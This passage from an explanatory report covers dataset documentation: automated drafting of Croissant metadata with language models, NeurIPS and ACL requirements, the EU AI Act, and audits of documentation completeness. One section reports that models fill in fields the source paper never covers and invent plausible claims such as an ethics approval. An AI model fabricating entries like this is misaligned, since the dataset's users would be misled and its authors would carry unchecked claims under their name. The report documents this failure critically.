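| `rai:hasSyntheticData`, `prov:wasDerivedFrom`, `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | Not covered | Not covered |

The high score for use cases covers only the extraction of intended uses, because CroissantMiner follows MLCommons' definition of the field. Most authors list these uses in their paper anyway. NeurIPS now asks for evidence of construct validity in the same field, and nobody has tested whether models can extract that evidence reliably.

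### Why a model should leave some fields empty

Arda and colleagues found that the 602 papers documented an average of 19.2 of the 30 fields (64%). Nobody checked most of the drafts behind this estimate, so the figures for the 102 checked papers are more reliable. Those papers contained nothing to extract for 35.6% of RAI entries and 11.9% of core entries, though the information may exist elsewhere, such as on a dataset card. Only 24% of the checked papers gave the dataset's licence, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored just 0.42 on that field.

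When a paper doesn't cover something, a model has to leave the field empty, because any answer would be a guess. If the invented team's paper did not mention an ethics review, a model might still write "A university ethics board approved the study", which is plausible because many papers contain such a sentence. A hospital reading the metadata could not tell that nobody had checked the claim, which would appear under the team's name. If the field is empty, the team can see that it still has to fill it in.

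Arda and colleagues found that models tend to fill in fields even when the paper has no answer, which helps explain why models do worse on sparsely documented papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.789 on the best-documented quarter of papers and 0.694 on the worst-documented quarter. Paper length made no difference.

Too much caution also causes omissions. Triage + Critique was designed to fill in a field only if the paper discussed it explicitly, and to delete long answers without a supporting quotation. It left more documented fields empty than any other design. This is a serious drawback for someone describing another person's dataset, but a minor one for creators, who can usually supply the missing information from memory.

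### Is drafting a good idea?

The best argument for drafting metadata automatically is the number of datasets. People added more than 32,000 a month to Hugging Face in 2025, according to Arda and colleagues. If each dataset had a paper describing it, drafting metadata for a month's worth with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $4,000. For older datasets whose creators have moved on, a draft may be the only RAI metadata anyone ever produces.

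A team releasing a single dataset also benefits, though less. Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors in the NeurIPS 2025 datasets track reported difficulties with their submission, mainly with hosting the data and generating Croissant metadata.

Researchers disagree about how much checking the drafts need. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a study of documents that describe AI models, concludes that automation could work with "minimal human oversight". In its test, 54% of the generated cards were entirely correct and most of the others had only a few minor errors. Nearly half therefore had at least one error, which is too many for a document that people use to decide whether a medical benchmark suits their patients. Arda and colleagues are more cautious and consider even their best system unfit for unattended use.

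Gebru and colleagues object that automation lets creators skip thinking about their dataset, which would be a problem even if every draft were accurate. A draft generated from a finished paper also comes too late to prompt most changes to the dataset. If nobody on the team in the invented example had thought about where its raters trained, a fluent draft could make the documentation look complete without anyone noticing the problem.

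This objection is strong against generating a datasheet, but much weaker against generating a Croissant file from a datasheet that people have already written, because the creators have done the thinking and the model mostly sorts their answers into fields.

Checking a draft is also a poor substitute for writing an answer, because the draft can influence reviewers. Arda and colleagues had annotators check ten papers again, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against the newly approved answers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The ranking of the other systems barely changed, but the result suggests that people often approve whichever reasonable answer they are shown, even when they would have accepted a different one.

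### A procedure for drafting and checking

The invented team could combine these methods as follows:

1. Generate the core fields from the data files, either on the hosting platform or with Croissant Baker. Check the column types, add any missing links between tables, and enter the licence by hand.
2. Write the datasheet without a model. Its answers on biases, personal information and possible harms then reflect what the team thinks before it has seen a draft.
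3. Give a model the full paper, the datasheet and the definition of each RAI field, all in one pass. Tell it to use no other knowledge, to leave a field empty if the documents don't cover it, and to quote the passage behind each entry. Don't include the test questions, because the model's provider might use them for training.
4. Ask someone who helped make the dataset to compare each entry with the quoted passage and the datasheet. They should look especially for missing details and for facts in the wrong field, the two most common faults in CroissantMiner.
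5. Fill in the empty fields. If nobody knows the answer, write that.
6. Validate the file, and have a named member of the team approve the final text.

Arda and colleagues suggest that authors review only the fields in which models are weakest, such as the publisher and the analysis of annotations. That makes sense for a journal that processes thousands of papers, but a team with one dataset can easily check all eight required RAI fields.

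For example, if the paper and the datasheet describe the raters only as "twelve clinicians", a good draft would repeat that and add nothing. During the check, a team member who had recruited the clinicians could point out that all four Spanish-language raters trained in Spain, and the team could add this to both the Croissant file and the datasheet.

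## Checking documentation at conferences and under the law

After a team approves its documentation, conference reviewers are often the first outsiders to check it. NeurIPS checks documentation with both software and reviewers. Legal duties apply to far fewer dataset creators, because most fall on companies that sell AI systems.

### A submission to NeurIPS 2026

If the invented medical benchmark had been ready for the 2026 NeurIPS deadline, 6 May, the team would first have had to host it. NeurIPS prefers Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, but accepts other sites if the data stays available after the conference. The choice affects how soon the test questions become public, because datasets on Hugging Face and OpenML have to be public at submission, while authors using Dataverse or Kaggle can share a private link with reviewers.

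The NeurIPS call for papers requires that reviewers be able to open the data without a personal request to the authors. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2026) allows gated access only if the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data. The access procedure must also be fast, open to a large part of the public, and sure to last for many years. A gate meant only to keep test questions out of training data would probably not qualify, and misusing the exception is grounds for desk rejection. Authors may keep a private hold-out set, but the public part must be the paper's main contribution. The invented team could write another 200 questions and keep them private, but it could not withhold most of its existing 1,200.

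It is less clear whether the team may encrypt the test questions with a public password. NeurIPS lets authors leave out the description of records if Croissant cannot handle a file type, and an encrypted archive seems a similar case. The team should still ask the track chairs first, because reviewers' software would fail to load the questions.

Next, the team downloads the core Croissant file from its platform or creates one itself. A paper does not need Croissant files for existing datasets that it only lightly processes, but it does need them if the processing is its main contribution. The 300 adapted questions are part of a new dataset, so the team's file has to cover them.

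The team then adds the eight RAI fields, for example in the online editor. NeurIPS also wants authors to address these topics in the main paper, if only to point readers to the details. Double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identity, became the default for the track in 2026, and authors must keep identifying details out of the Croissant file too. Yet in its editor, NeurIPS asks them to describe their team's institutional affiliations under `prov:wasGeneratedBy`. During review, the invented team could state where its raters trained and leave out the name of its university.

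Before uploading the file, the team runs it through the validator. NeurIPS warns that the online version can get stuck in a long loop when many people use it at once, and offers a copy that authors can run on their own computer. The team then submits the file and the dataset's address on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. The data must be final by the paper deadline, and datasets larger than 4 GB must come with a small sample.

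Several checks follow, and each has its own blind spots.

| Check | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Online validator, before submission | Invalid JSON, wrong structure, missing RAI fields, records that do not load | False, vague or irrelevant entries |
| Organisers' compliance checks, after the deadline | Submissions that clearly lack a valid Croissant file | Less obvious violations |
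| Automated report for reviewers | Broken addresses, unsuitable hosting, missing core or RAI fields | False, vague or irrelevant entries |
| Reviewers, from 29 May to 25 June | Placeholder text, vague entries, claims without support | Facts that leave no trace in the paper or data |
| Ethics reviewers, if a reviewer refers the paper | Doubtful consent, privacy or access arrangements | Problems that nobody refers to them |

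### Grounds for rejection

NeurIPS may desk-reject a paper if its Croissant file is invalid or contains empty or placeholder entries, or if reviewers can't reach the data.

The consequences of leaving out an RAI field are less certain. Under the hosting guidelines, a missing field can be grounds for rejection, but Vanschoren and colleagues wrote only that they would flag such submissions during review, and the call for papers merely "requests" the fields. Authors should treat all eight as compulsory because the rules don't guarantee them a chance to add a missing field later.

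NeurIPS may also remove an accepted paper from the conference and its proceedings if the authors don't make the dataset public by the deadline for the paper's final version. It reserves the same right if the dataset changes after submission in a way that invalidates the reviews. If the invented team found 20 wrong reference answers in July, correcting them quietly could lead NeurIPS to remove the paper, but leaving them would mislead users. The team would do best to tell the reviewers and publish the correction as a new version.

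### What reviewers add to the software

Consider three possible entries under `rai:dataBiases` for the invented benchmark:

- "None known."
- "All four Spanish-language raters trained in Spain, so some advice may be wrong for Latin America."
- "Our Spanish-language raters trained in four different countries."

The first is useless and the third is false, but a check for missing fields would accept all three. The software's only information about the raters is what the authors typed.

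A reviewer would probably object to the first entry. The third is harder to catch because it is specific and sounds careful. Reviewers can check some entries against the data, for instance by counting the adapted questions, but `questions.csv` doesn't show where anyone trained. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to accept a specific but false entry than an honest but vague one.

In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS calls the automated report "a helpful checklist" that does not replace professional judgement. NeurIPS tells reviewers to respond in proportion to the problem. Authors can fix small faults during the rebuttal period, when they reply to reviews in writing (22 to 27 July in 2026). Reviewers should report more serious gaps, and any empty or placeholder text, to the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews. The track bans reviewers from using language models in their reviewing.

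NeurIPS also asks reviewers to check that authors state the claims their dataset supports, with the assumptions and limits. The invented team could write that a higher score means safer replies to single written questions, assuming that the reference answers suit the patient's country. A reviewer can check that assumption against the entry on where the raters trained and see that it fails for Mexico. Writing only that the dataset is "the first trilingual set of medical safety questions" would not be enough, because that describes the data and not what a score means.

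Judging datasets is difficult even with complete documentation. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), dataset papers are less often technically wrong than papers about methods, and their value is more subjective. The chairs thought this could push review scores up and closer together, making it hard to separate papers with the same average. They therefore had senior area chairs rank the papers and justify the merits of any that scored below the track's average of 4.25. Complete metadata could become a tempting tiebreaker because it is easy to verify, but using it that way would reward paperwork more than good data.

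### Results from 2025 and 2026

Croissant files were voluntary at NeurIPS in 2024. According to Aroyo and colleagues, the tools were still immature and many authors found the process burdensome. The conference also encouraged datasheets, data statements and similar formats that year. It made Croissant files compulsory in 2025, after the main platforms had begun generating them.

Al Attrach and colleagues tried to retrieve a Croissant file for each of the 497 papers that the track accepted in 2025, and succeeded for 426 (85.7%). Of the 71 papers without a file, 69 had no public dataset address, often because they presented a method, a framework or a testing procedure. Only two of the 425 papers with an address lacked a file, which is close to full compliance. However, a retrievable file may still be incomplete.

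Hugging Face alone hosted the data for 321 of the 497 papers, followed by Kaggle with 36. NeurIPS reports that more than 80% of accepted papers used Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse or OpenML, while another 13% relied on their own hosting or other custom solutions. The first round of submissions had some gaps:

| Core field | Missing in the first round, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Licence | 11.9% |
| Description | 4.9% |
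| Address | 3.5% |
| Name | Less than 1% |

A platform can fill in a dataset's name and address automatically, but a person has to choose the licence. The RAI fields show the same pattern more strongly, and NeurIPS describes their adoption as minimal. Authors had to complete the core fields by the deadline, and software had made that easy. The RAI fields were still optional, and software had not made them easy to complete.

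NeurIPS also surveyed authors and reviewers after announcing its decisions. Of 851 authors, 82% described hosting as smooth and 16% had difficulties. Common problems were datasets of a terabyte or more, platforms' request limits, and instability just before the deadline. Automatic generation of Croissant files also sometimes failed for complex datasets.

About 58% of authors agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% thought that review quality still needed to improve. These are opinions rather than measurements, and authors who already knew whether their paper had been accepted may not have been neutral.

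Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers, about 6%, answered the survey. Of these, 69% found the automated reports useful, though several wanted them shorter. About 10% had trouble accessing the data, usually because of broken links or very large files. Another 11% had not inspected the dataset and relied on the paper. The share among all reviewers may well be higher, since those who put little effort into checking a dataset are probably also less likely to answer a survey about it.

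The requirement did not visibly deter authors. NeurIPS received 987 submissions to the track in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, when Croissant became compulsory. Growth slowed sharply that year. The chairs attribute this to the track's maturity, but it is unclear from the totals whether the requirement played a part.

NeurIPS states that it desk-rejected 2026 submissions that clearly failed to provide a valid Croissant file, and that its checks may have missed some other violations. It doesn't say how many papers it rejected. It also does not appear to have published how many submissions completed the RAI fields, so the effect of making them compulsory is still unknown. A high completion rate would be expected because software can check whether the fields are filled in. Judging the quality of the entries requires people to read them, as independent audits of documentation do.

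### A different approach at ACL conferences

Language technology conferences ask for much of the same information in another form. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has authors complete a checklist in the submission form. It does not ask for a Croissant file, but suggests datasheets, data statements and Hugging Face dataset cards as useful tools.

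| Topic | NeurIPS 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answers | Fields in a Croissant file | "Yes" with a section number, or "no" with a reason |
| Who must answer | Authors who contribute a dataset | All authors, on the questions relevant to their work |
| Intended use | What the data measures, with evidence | Intended use, and whether it fits the terms of the source data |
| Annotators' backgrounds | Under provenance or biases | A separate question on demographics and geography |
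| Automatic check of the data | Yes | Not part of the checklist |

The ACL question about annotators would suit the invented benchmark well. It explicitly covers basic geographic characteristics, so the team would have to think about Spain. At NeurIPS, the same fact could go in any of several long entries, and a reviewer might not notice if it were missing.

ACL authors may answer "no" without penalty if they have a good reason, such as having searched for a source's licence without finding one. This means they do not have to invent an answer to pass. Authors who systematically neither point to a section of their paper nor give a reason face desk rejection.

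ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would appear with their completed checklists, starting with EMNLP 2025. Misleading answers can already lead to desk rejection. Publishing the checklists adds a second deterrent because anyone who knows the dataset can spot a false answer. Readers can check a Croissant file in the same way if it stays with the public dataset, but they have to open the file to do so.

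### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mentions datasheets by name. Its Annex IV lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare before putting a system on the market. A provider is, roughly, a company or other body that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Two items in the annex concern data.

| Item in Annex IV | Information the provider has to give |
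|---|---|
| Data requirements, point 2(d) | Where relevant, datasheets on the training methods and training datasets, covering provenance, scope, main characteristics, selection, labelling and cleaning |
| Validation and testing, point 2(g) | The procedures, the main characteristics of the validation and testing data, the metrics, possible discriminatory effects, and signed and dated test reports |

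The word "datasheets" therefore applies to training data. A provider must describe its testing data, but the annex does not require a datasheet for it. If a company tested a high-risk medical chatbot on the invented benchmark, the team's datasheet would supply much of the description, and the company would add its own metrics and reports.

Article 10 of the Act also sets standards for the data itself. Testing data has to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It also has to reflect the place where people will use the system, to the extent the purpose requires. For a chatbot sold in Spain, the Spanish-language raters' training would help, but the company would still have to show that 400 questions chosen by the team represented what its patients ask.

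The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers should check the current consolidated text of the Act for their date, not older guides.

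Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have a separate duty under Annex XI. Since August 2025 they have had to document the data they use for training, testing and validation, where applicable, including its type and origin.

### Duties of a team that only releases a benchmark

Publishing a dataset doesn't make a researcher the provider of an AI system, because a dataset is not an AI system. Annex IV therefore does not apply to the invented team, even if a company later uses the team's questions to test a high-risk chatbot. In that case, the company has to produce the documentation.

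Supplying the benchmark to a company under a commercial deal might be different. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of the tools, services and components used in it, covering the information the provider needs. The Act's introductory text includes testing and evaluation among the purposes of such supplies, but whether a set of test questions counts is debatable. Suppliers that make their tools public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, though the introductory text encourages them to provide model cards and datasheets. Because the 300 adapted questions carry a non-commercial restriction, their licence might not qualify for the exemption, so the team should take legal advice before selling access.

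Other laws affect the team more directly. If the team works in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to its records about the 12 raters and to any of the 300 adapted questions that describe an identifiable patient. Research exemptions relax some of these rules but do not remove them all. Copyright and the source's licence also limit how the team may publish the adapted questions, regardless of a conference's policy.

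The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on a proposed standard for documenting datasets and models through its Zero Drafts project. NIST prepares an early text, collects comments, and passes the result to standards organisations, which may change it. The proposal creates no duty for the invented team for now, and a finished standard would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

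### A checklist for judging documentation

A reviewer or prospective user can learn a lot by comparing the documents with the data and with each other. The table applies eight questions to the invented benchmark, using the sample entries from its Croissant file.

| Question | Invented benchmark |
|---|---|
| Can I open the data and confirm that it is the version described? | Yes, if the download matches the checksum for version 1.0.0. |
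| Can I tell where each record came from, and which licence covers it? | Yes, if the origin columns are complete. They mark the 300 adapted questions and the 150 drafts. |
| What may I conclude from a score, and on what evidence? | Which chatbot gives more safe replies in each language. The evidence is three ratings per reference answer and a small baseline from doctors. |
| Would the entries on biases and limitations be equally true of another dataset? | No. They name Spain and explain which advice could be wrong. |
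| Do the entries account for all the data? | No. The entry on personal information covers the 750 new and 300 adapted questions, but not the 150 drafted by a language model. |
| Do the documents agree with each other? | No. The team writes that it publishes where each language group trained, but gives this only for the Spanish-language raters. |
| Could someone else repeat the test? | No. The entries do not explain who judges a chatbot's replies, or what prompt to use. |
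| Will anyone correct errors? | Unclear. The file has no maintenance plan, so the datasheet has to provide one. |

This example could include every required RAI field and pass the validator, yet half of the questions expose a gap. The team could close most of the gaps with a sentence or two each, so a reviewer could reasonably leave them to the rebuttal. The missing scoring procedure is more serious, and if the paper doesn't describe it either, the reviewer should tell the area chair.

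The disagreement about the raters is the easiest to miss, because the entry on Spain is so candid. But the English-language raters may have trained in the United Kingdom, where the emergency number is 999, or in the United States, where it is 911. A hospital in London would need to know which before relying on the English scores.

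## How complete published documentation is

Audits consistently find large gaps in published documentation, but their estimates of the size of the gaps differ, largely because they define completeness differently. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) used software to look for headings with text under them. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) counted any answer that a reader could find. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) had reviewers judge whether the documentation was good enough. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) gave partial credit and scored benchmarks' code as well as their documents.

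| Audit | Sample | Where the auditors looked | What counts as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face | Dataset cards | All five recommended sections contain text |
| Rondina and colleagues | 100 popular datasets on four platforms | The page where people download the data | Every applicable yes-or-no question gets a "yes" |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 30 NeurIPS datasets | Papers and accompanying documents | Reviewers pass all 18 elements |
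| Reuel and colleagues, *BetterBench* | 24 benchmarks | Official websites, papers and code | The benchmark fully meets all 46 criteria |
| Reuel and colleagues, *Evaluation Cards* | 635 benchmarks | Records that software had collected | All 28 fields have a value |

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Yang and colleagues examined every dataset on Hugging Face on 16 March 2023. Of the 24,065 datasets, 14,011 had a dataset card file, but 6,578 of those files were empty. That left 7,433 datasets, or 30.9% of the total, with any text on their card.

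Popular datasets had much fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86% had text in all five sections of the recommended template, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The software searched for the template's exact section titles, so it would have missed good information under other headings.

One of the five sections covers social impact, biases and other limitations. It took up only 2.1% of the words on the 100 most popular cards, while the description and the structure of the data took up 36.2% and 33.6%. Some imbalance is reasonable, because describing every column takes more space than a warning. The bigger problem is that creators often left the section empty. When they did write it, it averaged 98 words, which would be enough to explain that all four Spanish-language raters trained in Spain and what could go wrong as a result.

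Datasets with text on their card received 95.0% of all downloads, but this does not show that writing a card attracts users. Just 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, and most heavily downloaded datasets had cards, so the 95.0% largely describes a small group of very popular datasets. These may have become popular before they had cards, since creators have more reason to document a dataset that thousands of people use. A well-funded team may also be more likely to produce both a useful dataset and a good card. Yang and colleagues compared cards and downloads at a single point in time and describe the link only as a possible correlation. Tracking downloads before and after creators added a card, and comparing them with downloads of similar datasets that never got one, would give stronger evidence.

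The figures are also old. Hugging Face now has more than 500,000 public datasets, according to Arda and colleagues, so at least 95% of them are newer than the audit. A more recent study of the platform, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), covers AI models instead of datasets. It describes turning models' public pages into machine-readable inventories. Every valid inventory had all the required fields, but on average only 19.5% of the model-card documentation was present. This suggests that thin documentation was still common on the platform in 2026, at least for models.

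### Popular datasets on four platforms

Rondina and colleagues chose 25 popular datasets from each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They adapted most of their questions from datasheets and recorded whether each dataset's download page contained the answer. Very few datasets had more than half of the information they looked for. The paper appeared online in 2025 but was first published in 2023, so it is no more current than the Hugging Face audit.

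| Information | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the dataset for | 95% |
| Number of records | 90% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the creators acquired the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Who collected it, and for what pay | 8% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| List of known errors | 0% |
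| How they manage older versions | 0% |

Uses were the best-documented topic overall, and collection and processing the worst. Despite the high score for uses, only two of the 100 datasets came with a warning about unsuitable uses. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on consent.

Documentation of maintenance and licences varied widely by platform. All 25 datasets on Hugging Face had information about updates, while none on OpenML or UC Irvine did. Every dataset on OpenML and UC Irvine had a licence, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the platforms' metadata, since information was usually present where the platform had a place for it. This is a good argument for giving unsuitable uses their own field, although having a field doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

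Some of the missing information is probably in papers, which the auditors deliberately did not read. Their approach makes sense for someone who finds a dataset through search and downloads it straight away. If the invented team mentioned its raters' training only in its paper, a hospital could easily use the questions without knowing about that training.

### Datasets at NeurIPS

Papers do seem to contain more. Bhardwaj and colleagues assessed 60 datasets from the NeurIPS datasets track. They used the first 30 to develop their scoring rubric and based their main results on the other 30, ten from each year from 2021 to 2023. The rubric draws on data curation, a field rooted in libraries and archives that aims to keep data usable over time. Two reviewers decided whether each of 18 elements, such as representativeness, met a minimum standard, and rated those that did against a standard of excellence.

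The reviewers agreed closely, with a median agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. They discussed their differences and could change their ratings, which may have raised the score.

The best dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. Reviewers passed every dataset on its purpose, suitability and reliability. Their judgements on collection, processing and annotation, the topics that download pages covered worst, were passes 93% of the time. Authors normally have to describe their methods to get a paper published, but nobody requires them to copy the description to the download page.

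No dataset passed the two elements that required authors to quantify the environmental footprint of making the dataset and to state how their own backgrounds might have influenced it. A dataset that missed both could score at most 89%, so the best dataset met nearly all the other standards. The rubric therefore makes documentation look somewhat worse than it is for a user who mainly wants to interpret a benchmark score.

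The standard for passing could also be low. For reliability, authors only had to describe what the data represented. Some passed by describing the videos from which they had taken screen captures, although nobody else could watch those videos to check. On ethics, fewer than 20% of ratings gave even partial credit for excellence. Authors who covered consent, for example, tended to write only what the conference's checklist required.

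Documentation did not improve over the three years, even though NeurIPS added requirements. The median dataset met 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. The share with a datasheet or similar structured document fell from 80% to 50%, but with ten datasets per year, that is a drop from eight to five, which could be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of improvement.

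NeurIPS authors still compare well with scientists who publish in data journals, which specialise in papers describing datasets. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares the two groups using 232 NeurIPS papers from the same three years.

| Information in the paper | NeurIPS | Data journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 65% | 8% |
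| Social concerns | 58% | 12% |
| Context of the speech, for language data | 72% | 17% |

This is most likely because NeurIPS asks about such matters, though the authors also come from different fields. Even so, more than a third of the NeurIPS papers did not explain where their data might fail to generalise. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* adds that the provenance of the track's datasets is often unclear because authors describe filtering and curation ambiguously.

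These audits all predate the compulsory RAI fields, and newer studies add little evidence about them. Al Attrach and colleagues compared their tool's output with Croissant files that authors had submitted in 2025, but only for structural details such as column types. Arda and colleagues report 64% coverage for papers, not for the Croissant files that authors submit. Neither study measures how authors responded when Vanschoren and colleagues announced the requirement for 2026.

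Such an audit would be slow but feasible. Bhardwaj and colleagues' reviewers needed about an hour per dataset once they had some practice. At that rate, having two reviewers check each of the 1,995 submissions of 2025 would have taken about 4,000 hours in total, while a random sample of 100 would have taken about 200.

### Benchmarks

Most of the datasets in these audits were not specifically for evaluation. For *BetterBench*, Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks, most of them widely used. At least two researchers scored each benchmark on every criterion from 0 to 15, where 10 means that the benchmark partly meets the criterion. They then agreed on a final score.

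| Stage | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Design | 10.8 |
| Documentation | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 9.6 |
| Implementation | 6.2 |

The documentation score includes the licence and limitations, as a datasheet would, but also code comments, a quick-start guide and acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue. The low implementation score is partly due to missing scripts, which left 17 of the 24 benchmarks with no easy way to reproduce their original results. For 14, the creators had neither repeated their tests on the same model nor reported any statistical uncertainty, so a user could not tell whether a small difference between two chatbots was real. Almost none of the benchmarks had standardised metadata, which is unsurprising because the audit dates from the year Croissant launched.

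The question set MMLU had the lowest usability score, 5.5, compared with 11.0 for the science questions in GPQA. The score combines implementation, documentation and maintenance. Yet developers of leading models routinely reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. MMLU became popular without being well documented or easy to use.

Reuel and colleagues did not judge construct validity, because that would require experts in each subject. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing could therefore still score well if it was thoroughly documented.

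*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, reports a much lower figure, with a median completeness of 10.7% (three of 28 fields) across 635 benchmarks. Their software had found matching descriptions for only 211 of these benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably had no description for it to read. The figure fairly measures what an automated system could find in its sources in 2026, but it almost certainly understates what benchmark creators have written.

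Maintenance is harder to judge because a fixed set of test questions doesn't need regular changes, so an old repository isn't necessarily neglected. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and classified 137 of their GitHub repositories and 96 of their Hugging Face datasets as stale. An old repository becomes a problem when someone finds wrong answers and nobody corrects them. The invented team could reassure users with a dated note that it still reads error reports, even if it has had nothing to fix.

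### Why creators leave gaps

To look for reasons, Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from a datasheet (*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 2022). Two of the researchers had helped write the original datasheet proposal, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems.

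The practitioners' usual documentation was ad hoc and short-sighted. They often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their dataset would need to know. For example, a team that has worked with its Spanish-language raters for a year may consider the raters' training too obvious to mention. The practitioners also did not connect the datasheet's questions with the harms those questions were meant to reveal. These problems help explain why creators describe columns at length but rarely warn about unsuitable uses. They can describe the columns by looking at the file, but to write a warning they have to imagine how someone else might misuse the data.

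The practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted documentation that suited their projects, fitted into the tools they already used and was automated where possible, although Gebru and colleagues had opposed automation. Heger and colleagues recommended more explicit prompts for reflection and clearer guidance on how a dataset's characteristics could lead to harm. Their study covered only fourteen people at one company, so it can't show how common these difficulties are, but Pushkarna and colleagues saw something similar at Google, where teams found explanations the hardest part of a Data Card to write.

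There is less direct evidence about what employers reward. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, cite earlier research that found a lack of clear purpose or organisational incentives for documentation. They looked for high-quality examples to study, but still found repetition and uneven detail in the ten datasheets and ten documents describing models that they chose. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly point out that work on data is often hidden and undervalued. Their results fit this explanation, since authors did best on the topics they needed to cover to publish a paper.

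The same incentives may affect published test results. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which both a model's developer and an outside evaluator had reported a score on the same benchmark. The developers had supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% on average. Companies get publicity from a high score whether or not anyone can reproduce it. But some outside evaluators may have used software that records the settings automatically, in which case better tools would improve reporting more than a greater willingness to document would.

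## Whether documentation changes how datasets are used

Documentation could change how people use a dataset in four ways, and each needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that documentation helps readers notice a problem does not show that it stops them from using the dataset.

| Possible effect | In the invented case | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers notice problems | A hospital in Mexico sees that all four Spanish-language raters trained in Spain | One small experiment, on training data |
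| Readers choose differently | The hospital picks another benchmark or asks a local clinician to check the answers | None for datasets; one study of AI models |
| Users obey stated limits | A developer keeps the test questions out of training | Studies of what people did with restricted or marked data, without comparison groups |
| Creators build better datasets | The team recruits a Mexican clinician before collecting ratings | None |

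### Noticing problems

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) reports what appears to be the only randomised experiment on datasheets. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers a fictional assignment in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. All the engineers received 171 photographs to consider as training data. Boyd had picked the photographs so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people.

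She randomly chose 11 of the engineers to also receive a datasheet based on Gebru and colleagues' questions. In it, she disclosed that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly male and white, and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to publication.

The engineers worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud as they considered whether and how to use the photographs. Boyd then interviewed them with increasingly direct questions, asking explicitly about ethical or legal issues only at the end.

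| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the 11 engineers with a datasheet read at least part of it, although three of them first remarked on its length and turned to something else. The engineer who did not read it was the only person in the study who never raised an issue.

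The difference in the first row (64% against 33%) looks large, but it could easily be chance. If the datasheet had no effect, the same 11 engineers would have raised an issue in either group. Of the 1,352,078 ways to choose 11 of the 23 people for the datasheet group, 15.0% put seven or more of those engineers in it. Another 7.0% put three or fewer in it, which are the splits at least as unlikely in the other direction. Together these give a two-sided p-value of about 0.22 (Fisher's exact test), so a datasheet with no effect would produce a result at least this unusual more than one time in five. The result doesn't show that datasheets are useless either, because a comparison of 23 people can reliably detect only a huge effect.

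Of the seven engineers in the datasheet group who raised issues, four raised their first while reading the datasheet, which gives some reason to believe the effect is real. The other three were looking at the photographs or the assignment, as were the four engineers who raised issues without a datasheet. Excluding issues raised while reading the datasheet, the groups were almost equal, at three of 11 and four of 12.

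One engineer at first joked that licences and confidentiality were irrelevant to the task. But after reading in the datasheet that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it, the engineer commented, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". The datasheet's full answer on this point was "No", so even a short, unflattering answer can be useful if it is honest.

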